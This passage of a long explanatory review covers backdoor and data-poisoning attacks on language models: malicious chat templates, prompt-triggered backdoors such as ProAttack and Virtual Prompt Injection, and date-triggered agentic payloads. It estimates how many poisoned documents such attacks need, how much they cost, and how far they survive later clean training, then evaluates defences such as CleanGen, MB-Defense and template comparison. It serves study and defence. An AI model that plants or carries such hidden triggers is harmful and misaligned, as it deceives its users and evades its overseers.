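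The main argument against calling this a backdoor is that nothing is wrong with the model. Fogel and colleagues themselves stress that it is following instructions in the system prompt, as it was trained to do. If the user replaces the template, the same weights give honest answers, whereas ProAttack's backdoor remains when the prompt changes. On this view, a malicious template is closer to a prompt injection that comes with the software.

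The two sides are describing different objects. The weights have no backdoor, but the file that the user downloaded does, and the user gets the same false answer either way. A tool that examines only the weights will miss the backdoor, and retraining the weights on clean data won't delete the added lines from the template. Comparing the template with the developer's original will reveal those lines, whereas comparing prompts could not reveal ProAttack's backdoor.

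Some of the other attacks fit the definition less well because they have no clear dormant state. In the version of ICLAttack that uses special wording, whoever writes the demonstrations also controls the wording around the user's text. Once that person starts using the special wording, it is added to every query, so the classifier is always biased towards one label. It is a backdoor only if someone sometimes uses a different prompt. The assistants in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* have hidden instructions to ask for personal details during the conversation. They do this without a trigger, so they aren't backdoored in this sense.

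People can read and delete these backdoors, but that only hurts the attacker if somebody looks. Hugging Face's automated scans didn't flag the modified files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it wasn't a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on a personal computer, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

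Reading the text may not reveal the backdoor either. A modified template contains a visible instruction to give wrong answers, unless the attacker has disguised it, but one of Pham and Le's prompts looks like ordinary advice with a few typing errors and doesn't mention the question it corrupts. Deleting the prompt would remove the backdoor, but the reader has no obvious reason to delete it. People who use a customised assistant on someone else's website usually can't see the system prompt, so they depend on the publisher or the platform to check it.

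## Who could plant such a backdoor, and how much data would it take?

Anyone with an account can publish a customised assistant with a malicious system prompt. Planting a backdoor in a model's weights is harder, because the attacker has to reach the training data or the model itself. The table lists five possible attackers, starting with the one who has the least control.

| Attacker | What they control | What they can't control | Example |
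|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who posts text on the web | their own text | which pages a developer collects and keeps, and all later training | false claims in pre-training data |
| A contributor to a shared instruction dataset | their own examples | other people's examples, and the training | Virtual Prompt Injection |
| The publisher of a dataset | every example, including the prompt wording | how the victim trains the model | ProAttack |
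| Someone who repackages an open model | the chat template, and the weights if they alter them | who downloads the file | a template that adds a hidden instruction |
| The model's own builder | the data, the training and the released files | how people use the model | a chatbot built to slant its answers |

A contributor may need only a few dozen examples. Xu and colleagues, for instance, poisoned 69 film reviews. Companies also buy training examples from outside contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that attackers could infiltrate these contractors, but that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the web.

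A publisher can poison a much larger share of a dataset, as ProAttack's main experiment required. Outsiders can sometimes take over part of a published dataset too, because some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the content. Someone who buys an expired address can change what later users download. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M at about $60. That would be about 40,000 examples, but they are images with captions, so the figure is more useful for estimating the price of access than for judging prompt triggers.

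### Repackaged models

Developers of open models usually release their weights at full precision. Other people then compress the models to run on ordinary computers, and many users download these versions. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, the format that bundles weights with a chat template, across about 180,000 repositories. GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the compressed models on the site.

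These files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, so the average template appeared in nearly 600 files. Each file has its own copy, so changing one doesn't affect the others, but an attacker could reuse a malicious version of a common template with many models. The harder part is getting people to download the altered file. Fogel and colleagues note that users treat high download counts as a sign of safety, and that GGUF files have no signature or record showing who changed them.

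A repackager willing to alter the weights has more options. Han and colleagues planted their false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, and anyone with a copy of an open model could attempt the same.

### A percentage or a number?

Papers on poisoning have usually stated how much data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, let the attacker control 0.1% of the pre-training data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison because developers train them on more text.

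Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger string.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. An increase of 50 meant noticeably damaged text, and the increase exceeded 200 in the backdoored models. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

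The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate.

In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a model that takes a harmful action once the date in its system prompt reaches a chosen year. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different amounts of poisoned and clean data. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when nearly half the data was poisoned, but it often did from about 1,000. Clean data still mattered for precision. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 backdoored models also took the harmful action on more than 2% of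 requests without the trigger.

The number of poisoned examples needed can vary with the payload, the model and the stage of training, so 250 isn't a universal threshold. Lelle's adapter needed 25 mislabelled examples, and Li and colleagues taught two models the false claim about McDonald's with 50. "Near-constant" means only that the number needed for a particular attack changes little as the clean data grows.

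### Why a common subject may be different

Clean data did weaken the Virtual Prompt Injection attack. The model's slant against Joe Biden shrank as Yan and colleagues added unslanted examples about him. Both this result and the seemingly contradictory one from Souly and colleagues make sense if only clean examples that contain the trigger counteract the poisoned ones.

Suppose there are $N$ poisoned examples and $D$ clean ones, and that a share $q$ of the clean examples contain the trigger. The poisoned share of all examples with the trigger is then

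$$s = \frac{N}{N + qD}$$

For a meaningless string, $q$ is practically zero, so $s$ stays close to 100% however much clean data the developer adds. But clean data does mention well-known people, which lowers $s$. With 52 poisoned examples about Biden and Alpaca's seven clean ones, $s = 52/59$, or 88%. If the dataset were 20 times larger with the same mix of subjects, 140 clean examples would mention him and $s$ would fall to 27%. The attacker would then need about 1,040 poisoned examples to get back to 88%.

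By this reasoning, the amount of poisoned data needed is better expressed as an absolute number when the trigger is a secret string and as a percentage when it is a common subject. Souly and colleagues tested only specific trigger strings, so their results don't settle whether this holds for subjects.

Some groups of users may also be easier to target because an attacker's text would face less competition. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers could more easily saturate the web in languages with little online text.

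### Does the backdoor survive until release?

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted with 250 documents survives the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model's output from English to German. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says the 250-document result applies to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex payload in a frontier model.

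*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up, tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. The researchers pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned to make the models output a harmful computer command. They then used only clean data to train the models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and operate a computer. They ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once.

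In the largest model, the backdoor survived all the clean training. It fired on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking string in the user's request, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task. The two tests used different kinds of request, so the gap may not be due to the strings alone.

With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in a matching run with the full set of about 500,000. Each figure comes from a single run. All the training sets were the same size, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters more. But the effect was very small even with 2,500 documents, ten times what Souly and colleagues needed. An attacker who needs a more complicated payload to survive realistic training would probably need far more than 250.

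### Getting text into the training data

The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* notes that almost anyone can create web content designed to corrupt a model. Creating the content doesn't guarantee that it will reach the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance for text posted in public comment sections:

- 3.4% of sampled web pages had comments.
- On 71.9% of those pages, an added comment survived the conversion from web page to plain text.
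- Filters for quality, language and other features then kept 5.5% of the remaining pages.

Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 of the comments into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million pages, which they consider feasible with automation. They simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites, so spam filters and moderators could make the number needed much higher. Other developers may also filter their data differently from the open pipeline the researchers copied.

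Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In another test by Graf and colleagues, this rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. The gibberish attack is the easiest backdoor to install in the laboratory, but in practice it may be less likely than ordinary-looking falsehoods to survive rewriting.

### Poisoning without a secret trigger

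The vaccine experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 had no secret trigger. It used more than twice as many poisoned tokens as the 250 gibberish documents, but harmful content rose by only 4.8%. The two studies measured different effects, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the formula for $s$ would suggest a weaker effect, because false claims about vaccines compete with all the accurate text about them in the training data, while a new string has no competing text.

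The researchers used the Pile, a public collection of training text. An account from NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, describes how someone could hide fake medical articles in a web page's code, where a crawler might collect them but visitors wouldn't see them. It also lists GPT-4 among the models the team poisoned, which is probably an error, since outsiders can't retrain GPT-4 from scratch. The study therefore shouldn't count as a successful attack on a commercial model.

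Graf and colleagues found that this kind of influence can fade before release. They trained models to favour one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger except the topic. The table shows how often each model gave the higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice when 0.1% of its pre-training tokens were poisoned.

| Model size and stage | Unpoisoned | Poisoned |
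|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, before instruction tuning | 55.3% | 73.9% |
| 65 million parameters, after instruction tuning | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, before instruction tuning | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, after instruction tuning | 51.3% | 54.0% |

The larger model lost most of the bias during instruction tuning. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with their backdoor working better in larger models after clean training. The two studies used different payloads and measures, so it isn't clear whether a distinctive trigger explains the difference.

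This kind of poisoning resembles an influence campaign, and Graf and colleagues compare their attacker to someone running a network of fake accounts. But flooding the web with text to spread particular claims as widely as possible is not in itself a backdoor attack, because a backdoor attacker wants the model to behave normally until the trigger appears. A chatbot might also repeat a campaign's claims because it has just found them in a web search, in which case its training may have played no part.

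The distinction is least clear when the trigger is a topic. Thousands of articles smearing a politician could affect a model's answers much as Virtual Prompt Injection does. Yan and colleagues' training examples differ because they teach the model how to answer any question about the politician, including ones the examples don't cover.

### Less work for the attacker

Designing a trigger and writing hundreds of natural-looking examples used to take considerable effort. In AutoBackdoor, a November 2025 system by Li and colleagues, an AI agent does most of this work by proposing the trigger, writing and checking the poisoned examples, and starting the fine-tuning.

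AutoBackdoor's backdoors were no stronger than handmade ones. In one test, the backdoor was meant to make models recommend McDonald's. With 200 poisoned examples, AutoBackdoor succeeded 94% to 96% of the time on three open models, and four older attacks succeeded 89% to 100% of the time. AutoBackdoor's main advantages are that it saves labour and produces less conspicuous examples. It scored 5 for stealth, compared with 2 to 3.7 for the older attacks.

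Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models themselves, as a builder or repackager could. A contributor could use the agent they used to write training examples, but would still have to get those examples into someone else's dataset.

### Someone has to use the prompt

The choice of trigger affects both how many people a backdoor reaches and how much clean data competes with it.

| Trigger | Who supplies it | Likely reach | Competing clean text |
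|---|---|---|---|
| Secret phrase | the attacker, or people who copy a prompt from the attacker | small unless the prompt becomes popular | almost none |
| Popular prompt wording | users who happen to phrase a request that way | depends on how common the wording is | some |
| Common subject | anyone who asks about it | potentially large | a great deal |

Suppose people ask a model 50,000 questions. If one question in 10,000 contains the phrase "please answer precisely", five questions will activate a template triggered by that phrase. About four of the answers will be wrong at the average error rate that Fogel and colleagues measured. If 1% of the questions are about Joe Biden, a model poisoned with Virtual Prompt Injection will answer about 220 of those 500 negatively, assuming the 44.5% rate from Yan and colleagues' test holds. Both usage rates are hypothetical. Fogel and colleagues chose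 phrases that they considered common among the people they wanted to target, but they don't report how often people type them.

Some triggers, such as the date used by Pallakonda and colleagues, don't depend on what anyone types. Many applications automatically put the current date in the system prompt. Once the chosen year arrived, every user of such an application would activate the backdoor, and tests run before then could miss it.

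### Cases outside the laboratory

Attackers have already put malicious models on Hugging Face, according to a 2025 report by the security company ReversingLabs that Fogel and colleagues cite. Those files contained malware, not a prompt trigger. The prompt-trigger attacks by Zhao, Xu, Yan, Fogel and their colleagues were all experiments, though Fogel and colleagues uploaded modified models to Hugging Face to test its scanners and later removed them.

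A real attack might be hard to recognise. Unpoisoned models also make mistakes and have biases, so a user who receives a false or one-sided answer has little reason to suspect a backdoor. Sabotage would be easiest to prove with a malicious chat template, because the added instruction remains in the downloaded file. For a poisoned dataset, an investigator would need the training examples. If the model is available only through a website, the investigator may be unable to inspect either the data or the weights.

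## Which defences work against prompt triggers?

The possible defences also depend on what the defender can access. A developer who has the training examples can filter them, and someone who downloads a model can retrain it. A person who uses a chatbot on a website can change only what they type.

Every defence assumes something about how backdoors work, and many of these assumptions suit a trigger like the string "cf" better than an ordinary question or a politician's name. The table lists the main defences in the order they act.

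| Stage | Defence | Assumption | Triggers in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | discard low-quality examples | poisoned answers are worse than ordinary ones | subjects |
| During training | add dummy backdoors, then remove them | the model treats all its backdoors alike | inserted text, sentence structure, writing style |
| After training | train the model to name its trigger | the trigger works when attached to almost any request | inserted text |
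| After training | smooth out jumps between layers (CROW) | a backdoor disturbs the model's internal processing | inserted words, subjects |
| In use | replace suspicious words (CleanGen) | a clean model would rarely write the payload | inserted words, subjects |
| In use | delete surprising words (ONION) | the trigger is an odd word | inserted text, ordinary questions, whole instructions |
| In use | rewrite the sentence structure (SCPD) | the trigger doesn't survive rewriting | ordinary questions |

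### Filtering the training data

Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI) leaves traces in the training data because answers written under a hidden instruction don't quite fit the plain questions paired with them. Yan and colleagues tried to catch these examples with a filter from AlpaGasus, a 2023 method for training a better model on less data. ChatGPT scores every answer in the dataset for accuracy from 0 to 5, and the developer discards those below a threshold.

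The filter kept about 9,200 of 52,002 examples. The third column below converts the published percentages into approximate numbers of examples. The last column shows how much, without filtering, the attack lowered the quality of the model's answers about the subject on a ten-point scale.

| Attack | Poisoned share after filtering (1% before) | Poisoned examples left, of 520 | Loss of answer quality |
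|---|---|---|---|
| Criticise OpenAI | 0.03% | 3 | 2.6 |
| Insert code in Python programs | 0.07% | 6 | not rated |
| Praise OpenAI | 0.13% | 12 | 1.0 |
| Criticise Joe Biden | 0.15% | 14 | 2.0 |
| Criticise abortion | 0.70% | 64 | 1.0 |
| Praise abortion | 0.90% | 83 | 0.7 |
| Praise Joe Biden | 1.14% | 106 | 0.7 |

In the first four rows, filtering reduced the hidden instruction's effect to roughly the effect the same instruction has on a clean model. In the other three, it only weakened the attack. For praise of Biden, the filter raised the share of poisoned examples because it discarded ordinary examples slightly more often than poisoned ones.

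The filter tends to work best when the slant lowers the quality of the answers the most, because it detects poor answers rather than slant itself. An answer that praises Biden can be accurate and well written, so ChatGPT is unlikely to give it a low score. An attacker who checked the poisoned answers for quality before submitting them would probably get more of them past the filter.

The result for criticism of Biden is surprisingly good, given that 14 poisoned examples remained. They made up 0.15% of the filtered data, whereas poisoning 0.05% of the unfiltered data had made 26% of answers negative. The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share, or the 14 that remained may have been the least slanted.

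A quality filter would have even less to detect in ProAttack's training data, because the questions are sensible and the labels are correct. Counting how often each prompt appears with each label should work better. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an earlier filter of this kind, which removes words strongly correlated with one label. This approach works only for classification, because free text has no labels to count.

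In ProAttack's main experiment on film reviews, all 1,000 examples with the trigger question had the target label. If the two classes were equally common and prompts were assigned at random, the chance of even ten such examples all having that label would be about 1 in 1,000. Counting labels for each whole prompt would still find the more precise attack, Contrastive Shortcut Injection (CSI), but counting them for each word could miss it, because CSI's near-copies of the trigger put every trigger word in both classes.

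Zhao and colleagues did not test a count like this. They suggest that future defences could isolate poisoned examples by their internal vectors, which formed a separate cluster in the backdoored model.

Developers can also add ordinary examples to counteract the poisoned ones. This weakened the slant against Biden and worked even better against the attack on Python programs. When Yan and colleagues increased ordinary Python examples from 0.25% to 1% of the training data, the share of programs with the inserted code fell from 17.1% to 1.2%. But they point out that nobody can prepare extra examples for every controversial subject.

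### Adding dummy backdoors

A developer who can't find the poisoned examples may still be able to weaken their effect. Kim and Lee's method, MB-Defense, adds dummy backdoors to the model and then removes them, which is intended to remove the attacker's backdoor too.

The developer chooses four meaningless strings as dummy triggers and pairs each with its own sequence of random words. Each pair goes into 1% of the training examples. After training, the model contains the attacker's backdoor and the four dummy ones. The developer then takes 128 examples that someone has checked by hand, adds the dummy triggers and trains the model to answer normally anyway. For each example, the loss is

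$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(x, y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the ordinary request, $y$ is its normal answer, $x_d$ is the request with a dummy trigger and $y_d$ is the sequence of random words. The cross-entropy term, CE, preserves the model's ability to answer ordinary requests. In the second term, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer, $\sigma$ maps the ratio to a number below 1, and $\lambda$ is the term's weight, set to 0.1. The loss falls as the normal answer becomes more likely than the random words.

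This formula doesn't include the attacker's trigger, so the method can remove that backdoor only if the model processes the real and dummy triggers in similar ways. To test this, Kim and Lee measured how each trigger shifted the model's internal vectors. The two main directions of the shift caused by the attacker's trigger accounted for 30% to 38% of the shift caused by the dummy triggers, compared with at most about 0.1% for random directions. The two kinds of backdoor therefore overlap considerably, though far from completely.

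The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, when the payload was an insulting reply. The attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data.

| Trigger | No defence | ONION | Retraining on 128 clean examples | MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless string | 48.6% | 33.5% | 30.7% | 0.5% |
| Unrelated sentence about a film | 82.1% | 77.7% | 69.3% | 0% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 87.6% | 83.4% | 79.8% | 0% |
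| Request rewritten in GPT-4o's style | 60.6% | 31.8% | 7.3% | 0% |

In the last two rows, the trigger is the form of the whole request, so these are tests of prompt triggers. Kim and Lee report the same pattern for a more natural trigger that could appear in an ordinary user's prompt. But they did not test subjects, and their payloads were insults and refusals, which differ from a normal answer much more obviously than a subtle slant does.

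The defence also reduced accuracy somewhat. In the tests with insults, Qwen3-8B followed 77% to 81% of ordinary instructions correctly after MB-Defense. Kim and Lee compare this with 78% to 85% for the poisoned models, but a model trained on clean data reached 90%.

A more serious problem is that the result depends heavily on the number of dummy triggers. In tests on a smaller Qwen model, four dummy triggers kept the ASR at 0.5% or below for all four attacks. With six, it ranged from 38.5% to 97.2%. With one, the defence stopped three attacks but left the sentence-structure trigger working 99.1% of the time. Kim and Lee suggest that too many dummy triggers teach the model to react to anything unusual. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't test which number works.

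### Getting a model to name its trigger

Someone who receives a finished model can try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger, or look for the trigger first. Xu and colleagues tested the first approach against their poisoned instructions, using SEAM, which retrains the model on randomly labelled data to erase the backdoor. SEAM reduced the attack success rate more than the other two existing defences they tested, ONION and RAP, but it lowered ordinary accuracy so much that they considered it less practical.

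If the defender knows the trigger, retraining can be more selective. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, train a poisoned model to name its own trigger. Asking the model without this training doesn't work, because a model that has learned to respond to a trigger with some behaviour usually can't infer the trigger from the behaviour.

Their method begins by adding reversed copies of the training data, in which the model sees an answer and has to produce the question. Reinforcement learning follows, which means that the model tries different outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The model guesses a trigger, and the researchers attach the guess to ten requests of the kind the attacker wanted to exploit. The reward is

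$$R = \frac{E + E \cdot L}{2}$$

where $E$ is the share of the ten requests that produce the bad behaviour and $L$ is a score for shortness. A guess of one token has an $L$ of 1, and one of 20 tokens has an $L$ of about 0.5. If a one-token guess works on eight requests, its reward is 0.8. A guess of 20 tokens that works equally well gets about 0.6, and a guess that never works gets nothing, however short it is.

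Good guesses are rare at first, so training saves promising ones and reuses them. Without this step, the model guessed one test trigger correctly 13 times but still failed to learn it.

Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the models' best guesses had almost no words in common with the real triggers. Afterwards, the average overlap was between 54% and 100%, depending on the backdoor. The researchers then retrained the poisoned models to behave normally when the guessed triggers appeared. This reduced the attack success rate from between 54% and 100% to 5.1% or less in all five cases.

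One of the five triggers was four words in a fixed order, and the attacker had trained the model to ignore partial versions. The method therefore works on at least one precise trigger, a kind that other scanners may miss. Retraining had side effects. One model's score on a test of needless refusals fell from 86.8% to 70.4%.

All five triggers were pieces of text that an attacker inserts into a request. The method should extend to some prompt wordings, since a researcher can attach a guessed question to many different reviews. As it stands, it doesn't suit triggers that are subjects. Attaching "Joe Biden" to a request for a bread recipe doesn't turn the request into a question about Biden, so the correct guess would earn little reward.

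The defender also needs to know the payload to recognise the bad behaviour, and needs the original training data to make the reversed copies and retrain the model. Someone who has only downloaded a suspicious model has neither the training data nor knowledge of the payload.

### Looking for traces inside the model

Other defences look for traces of the backdoor in the model's internal vectors or weights. LMSanitator, for example, searches for the fixed vectors that BToP's triggers produce at the blank. It is designed to detect an inserted trigger word in a shared model, so there is no particular reason to expect it to detect ProAttack, which ties a question to a label without fixing a vector in advance.

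Khilar looked for the trigger in the fine-tuned weights. For the backdoor that made a model agree with wrong capital cities, Khilar could read the trigger, an opening phrase, from those weights. This trigger was also a fixed phrase, so the result doesn't show that the approach could identify a trigger that is a subject or a style.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which passes a set of vectors to the next. These vectors change fairly steadily from layer to layer when the text is ordinary, but a triggered backdoor can make them jump. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model to keep the changes steady, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload.

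Das and colleagues tested CROW on slanted models, including ones poisoned with VPI. CROW removed the slant caused by the weaker subject attack that used ordinary fine-tuning. The average negativity score fell from 0.21 to 0.12, about the same as an unpoisoned model's 0.13. But the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 43% to 32%, and guessing gives about 25%.

Against VPI, CROW barely changed the average slant and sometimes increased it. In the version of the attack that trains on a normal answer followed by a slanted one, the negativity score for Biden rose from 0.45 to 0.67 after CROW when all the training data was poisoned. CROW removes the jump in the model's processing that a sudden switch to a fixed phrase causes. VPI teaches the model to write about a subject in a particular tone, which may not cause such a jump.

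### Checking each word against a clean model

Das and colleagues had much better results with CleanGen, which leaves the suspect model unchanged and corrects its output as it writes. At each step, CleanGen compares the suspect model's probabilities with those of a clean model. If the suspect model is far more likely than the clean model to write a word, CleanGen uses the clean model's choice instead. Suppose the suspect model gives "costly" a 40% probability of being the next word in a sentence about Biden's health care plan, and the clean model gives it 2%. CleanGen would replace the word because the suspect model is 20 times as likely to write it.

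The table gives averages over the three subjects and four poisoning rates in attacks that planted a negative slant. The unpoisoned model scores 0.13 for negativity and 46% on MMLU.

| Attack | Negativity, no defence | Negativity, CROW | Negativity, CleanGen | MMLU, CROW | MMLU, CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI (subject) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 40% | 46% |
| VPI with a normal answer first | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 33% | 46% |
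| EmbedX (single words) | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 38% | 45% |

CleanGen removed nearly all of the slant and kept the MMLU scores close to normal. It works on subject triggers because it relies only on the payload being text that a clean model would be unlikely to write, so it doesn't need to find the trigger. This makes it better suited to targeted misinformation than defences that search the input for anomalies.

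Das and colleagues say the defence's main drawback is the computing resources it needs, since the defender has to keep two models in memory. Their test was also unusually easy for the defence, because the clean model was the original Llama 2, from which they had made all the poisoned models. A defender who has the original and doesn't need anything the suspect model adds could use the original instead.

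CleanGen is useful when the suspect model has learned something the clean one lacks, such as a company's product catalogue. But correct answers about the catalogue might also look suspicious, because the clean model would assign them low probability. The MMLU scores don't measure how much of this knowledge would survive. A different clean model might also have the same slant, for instance if its developers had trained it on the same poisoned dataset, and CleanGen would then correct little.

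### Deleting words or rewriting sentences

ONION and SCPD change the input before the model reads it. ONION removes each word in turn and measures how much the perplexity of the text falls:

$$s_i = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(x \setminus w_i)$$

Here $\text{PPL}(x)$ is the perplexity of the whole text, and $x \setminus w_i$ is the text without its $i$-th word. If removing "cf" from a review lowers the perplexity from 300 to 80, "cf" scores 220 and ONION deletes it. No word is out of place in the prompt "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?", so none should have a high score.

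SCPD instead rewrites the text in a fixed sentence structure to try to remove the trigger. Zhao and colleagues tested both defences on ProAttack.

| Dataset | BERT size | ASR, no defence | ASR, ONION | ASR, SCPD | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, ONION | Clean accuracy, SCPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | base | 100% | 75.00% | 41.23% | 91.68% | 89.23% | 75.45% |
| SST-2 | large | 99.92% | 81.35% | 31.91% | 93.00% | 91.92% | 77.21% |
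| OLID | base | 100% | 97.48% | 98.91% | 84.49% | 84.26% | 74.01% |
| OLID | large | 100% | 99.58% | 98.74% | 84.57% | 83.10% | 74.13% |
| AG's News | base | 99.54% | 97.20% | 38.80% | 93.55% | 93.34% | 78.39% |
| AG's News | large | 99.03% | 54.78% | 21.15% | 93.80% | 92.92% | 79.45% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that ProAttack evades both defences. This is true of most of the ONION results, but SCPD greatly reduced the ASR on two of the three datasets. Its effect on SST-2 may be larger than the remaining 41% ASR suggests. The base model misclassified a quarter of the ordinary reviews after SCPD rewrote them, so some of that 41% probably consisted of mistakes unrelated to the backdoor.

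SCPD is still a poor defence in practice, because it lowered accuracy by 14 to 16 points on those two datasets. On OLID it lowered accuracy by about 10 points and had almost no effect on the attack. Zhao and colleagues don't explain why the offensive-tweet classifiers were so resistant, or why ONION worked much better on the large news classifier than on the base one.

ONION was even less effective against the rewritten instructions that Xu and colleagues used as triggers. It lowered the average ASR by 1.07 points on film reviews, 3.52 on forum posts, 0.35 on tweets and 0.67 on questions. The instructions were fluent sentences from ChatGPT and contained no odd words for ONION to delete. ProAttack's prompts include a blank and a colon, which may have given ONION a little more to remove.

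Triggers made of odd words can also evade detection. Shen and colleagues used ONION to detect their five inserted triggers, and its accuracy was between 48.9% and 52.7%, close to chance. One trigger consisted of four rare words. Deleting one word at a time may have changed the perplexity little because the other three remained.

RAP, the other input defence that Xu and colleagues tried, adds a small disturbance to a text and measures how much the model's confidence falls. A strong trigger should keep confidence high despite the disturbance. RAP didn't stop the instruction attack either.

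### Does rewriting the prompt protect a user?

People can do their own version of SCPD by wording a request differently. Whether this helps depends on how precise the trigger is.

Changing a few words in a prompt is usually enough to avoid CSI's narrow trigger, and it would also defeat a malicious chat template that searches for an exact phrase. Such precise triggers are easy for users to avoid but hard for auditors to find. Changing a few words does little against ProAttack, because near-copies of its trigger also activate it. Rewriting offers no protection when the trigger is the subject of the prompt, because the new wording is still about the same person or issue.

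Automatic rewriting could also activate a backdoor. In one of the attacks that Kim and Lee tested, the trigger was the style GPT-4o uses when it rewrites a request. A company that used GPT-4o to paraphrase every incoming prompt might activate such a backdoor for all its users. A different paraphrasing model would be less likely to do so.

### Adding examples or warnings to the prompt

A user can also add text that points the model towards the right answer, instead of changing the suspicious wording. Xu and colleagues placed correctly labelled demonstrations in the prompt, two for each possible label. They tested this on the base and chat versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The chat version was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for poisoned instructions.

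| Model | Film reviews | Forum posts | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.5% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Base, with demonstrations | 48.6% | 64.3% | 33.6% |
| Chat | 76.3% | 45.6% | 72.2% |
| Chat, with demonstrations | 42.2% | 28.5% | 10.4% |

Demonstrations helped in every case and required no access to the weights. These are correctly labelled examples placed just before the model answers, and they compete with the link it learned between the instruction and the attacker's label. Even in the better case, the model labelled 42.2% of negative film reviews as positive. The method also requires correct examples, which are easy to provide for film reviews but much harder for an open question about a politician.

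Xu and colleagues suggest that RLHF can also mitigate backdoors, but the chat model they poisoned had already completed RLHF. Their result shows that this model was harder to poison, but they didn't test whether RLHF would remove an existing backdoor. Kim and Lee cite earlier work in which hidden behaviour survived such training. Shen and colleagues explain that safety training uses requests without the trigger, so the backdoor rarely activates and training has little to correct.

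That explanation fits a trigger that is a secret string better than one that is a common question or subject. Human raters would probably see some answers about a well-known politician, and they could mark down the slanted ones. Whether this would remove the slant depends on how many such answers they saw and whether they noticed it.

A general warning in the prompt works less well than demonstrations. Yan and colleagues added a request to answer accurately and avoid bias, which had almost no effect on the slant of poisoned Alpaca models. It reduced poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo's negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still well above the clean model's 0.5%. They conclude that measures taken at the time of use may not be enough against a backdoor planted in training. That seems true of warnings, but CleanGen's results suggest that some other measures taken at the time of use can be enough.

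### Checking chat templates

Retraining a model won't remove a backdoor from its chat template, so the simplest defence is to compare the template with the developer's original. A program can flag any differences in a fraction of a second, but someone has to read them, because people who repackage models sometimes change a template for good reasons, such as fixing an error. Hugging Face could do much of this review once for all its users. One person spending half an hour on each template could read the 3,130 distinct ones in the site's GGUF files in about 1,600 hours. The site could then warn users about any template not on an approved list.

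Comparison requires a trustworthy original, which signed provenance can identify. The developer creates a digital signature for a file with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character of the file has changed. GGUF files have no such signature, so a user can't tell whether the template came from the developer or from the person who compressed the model.

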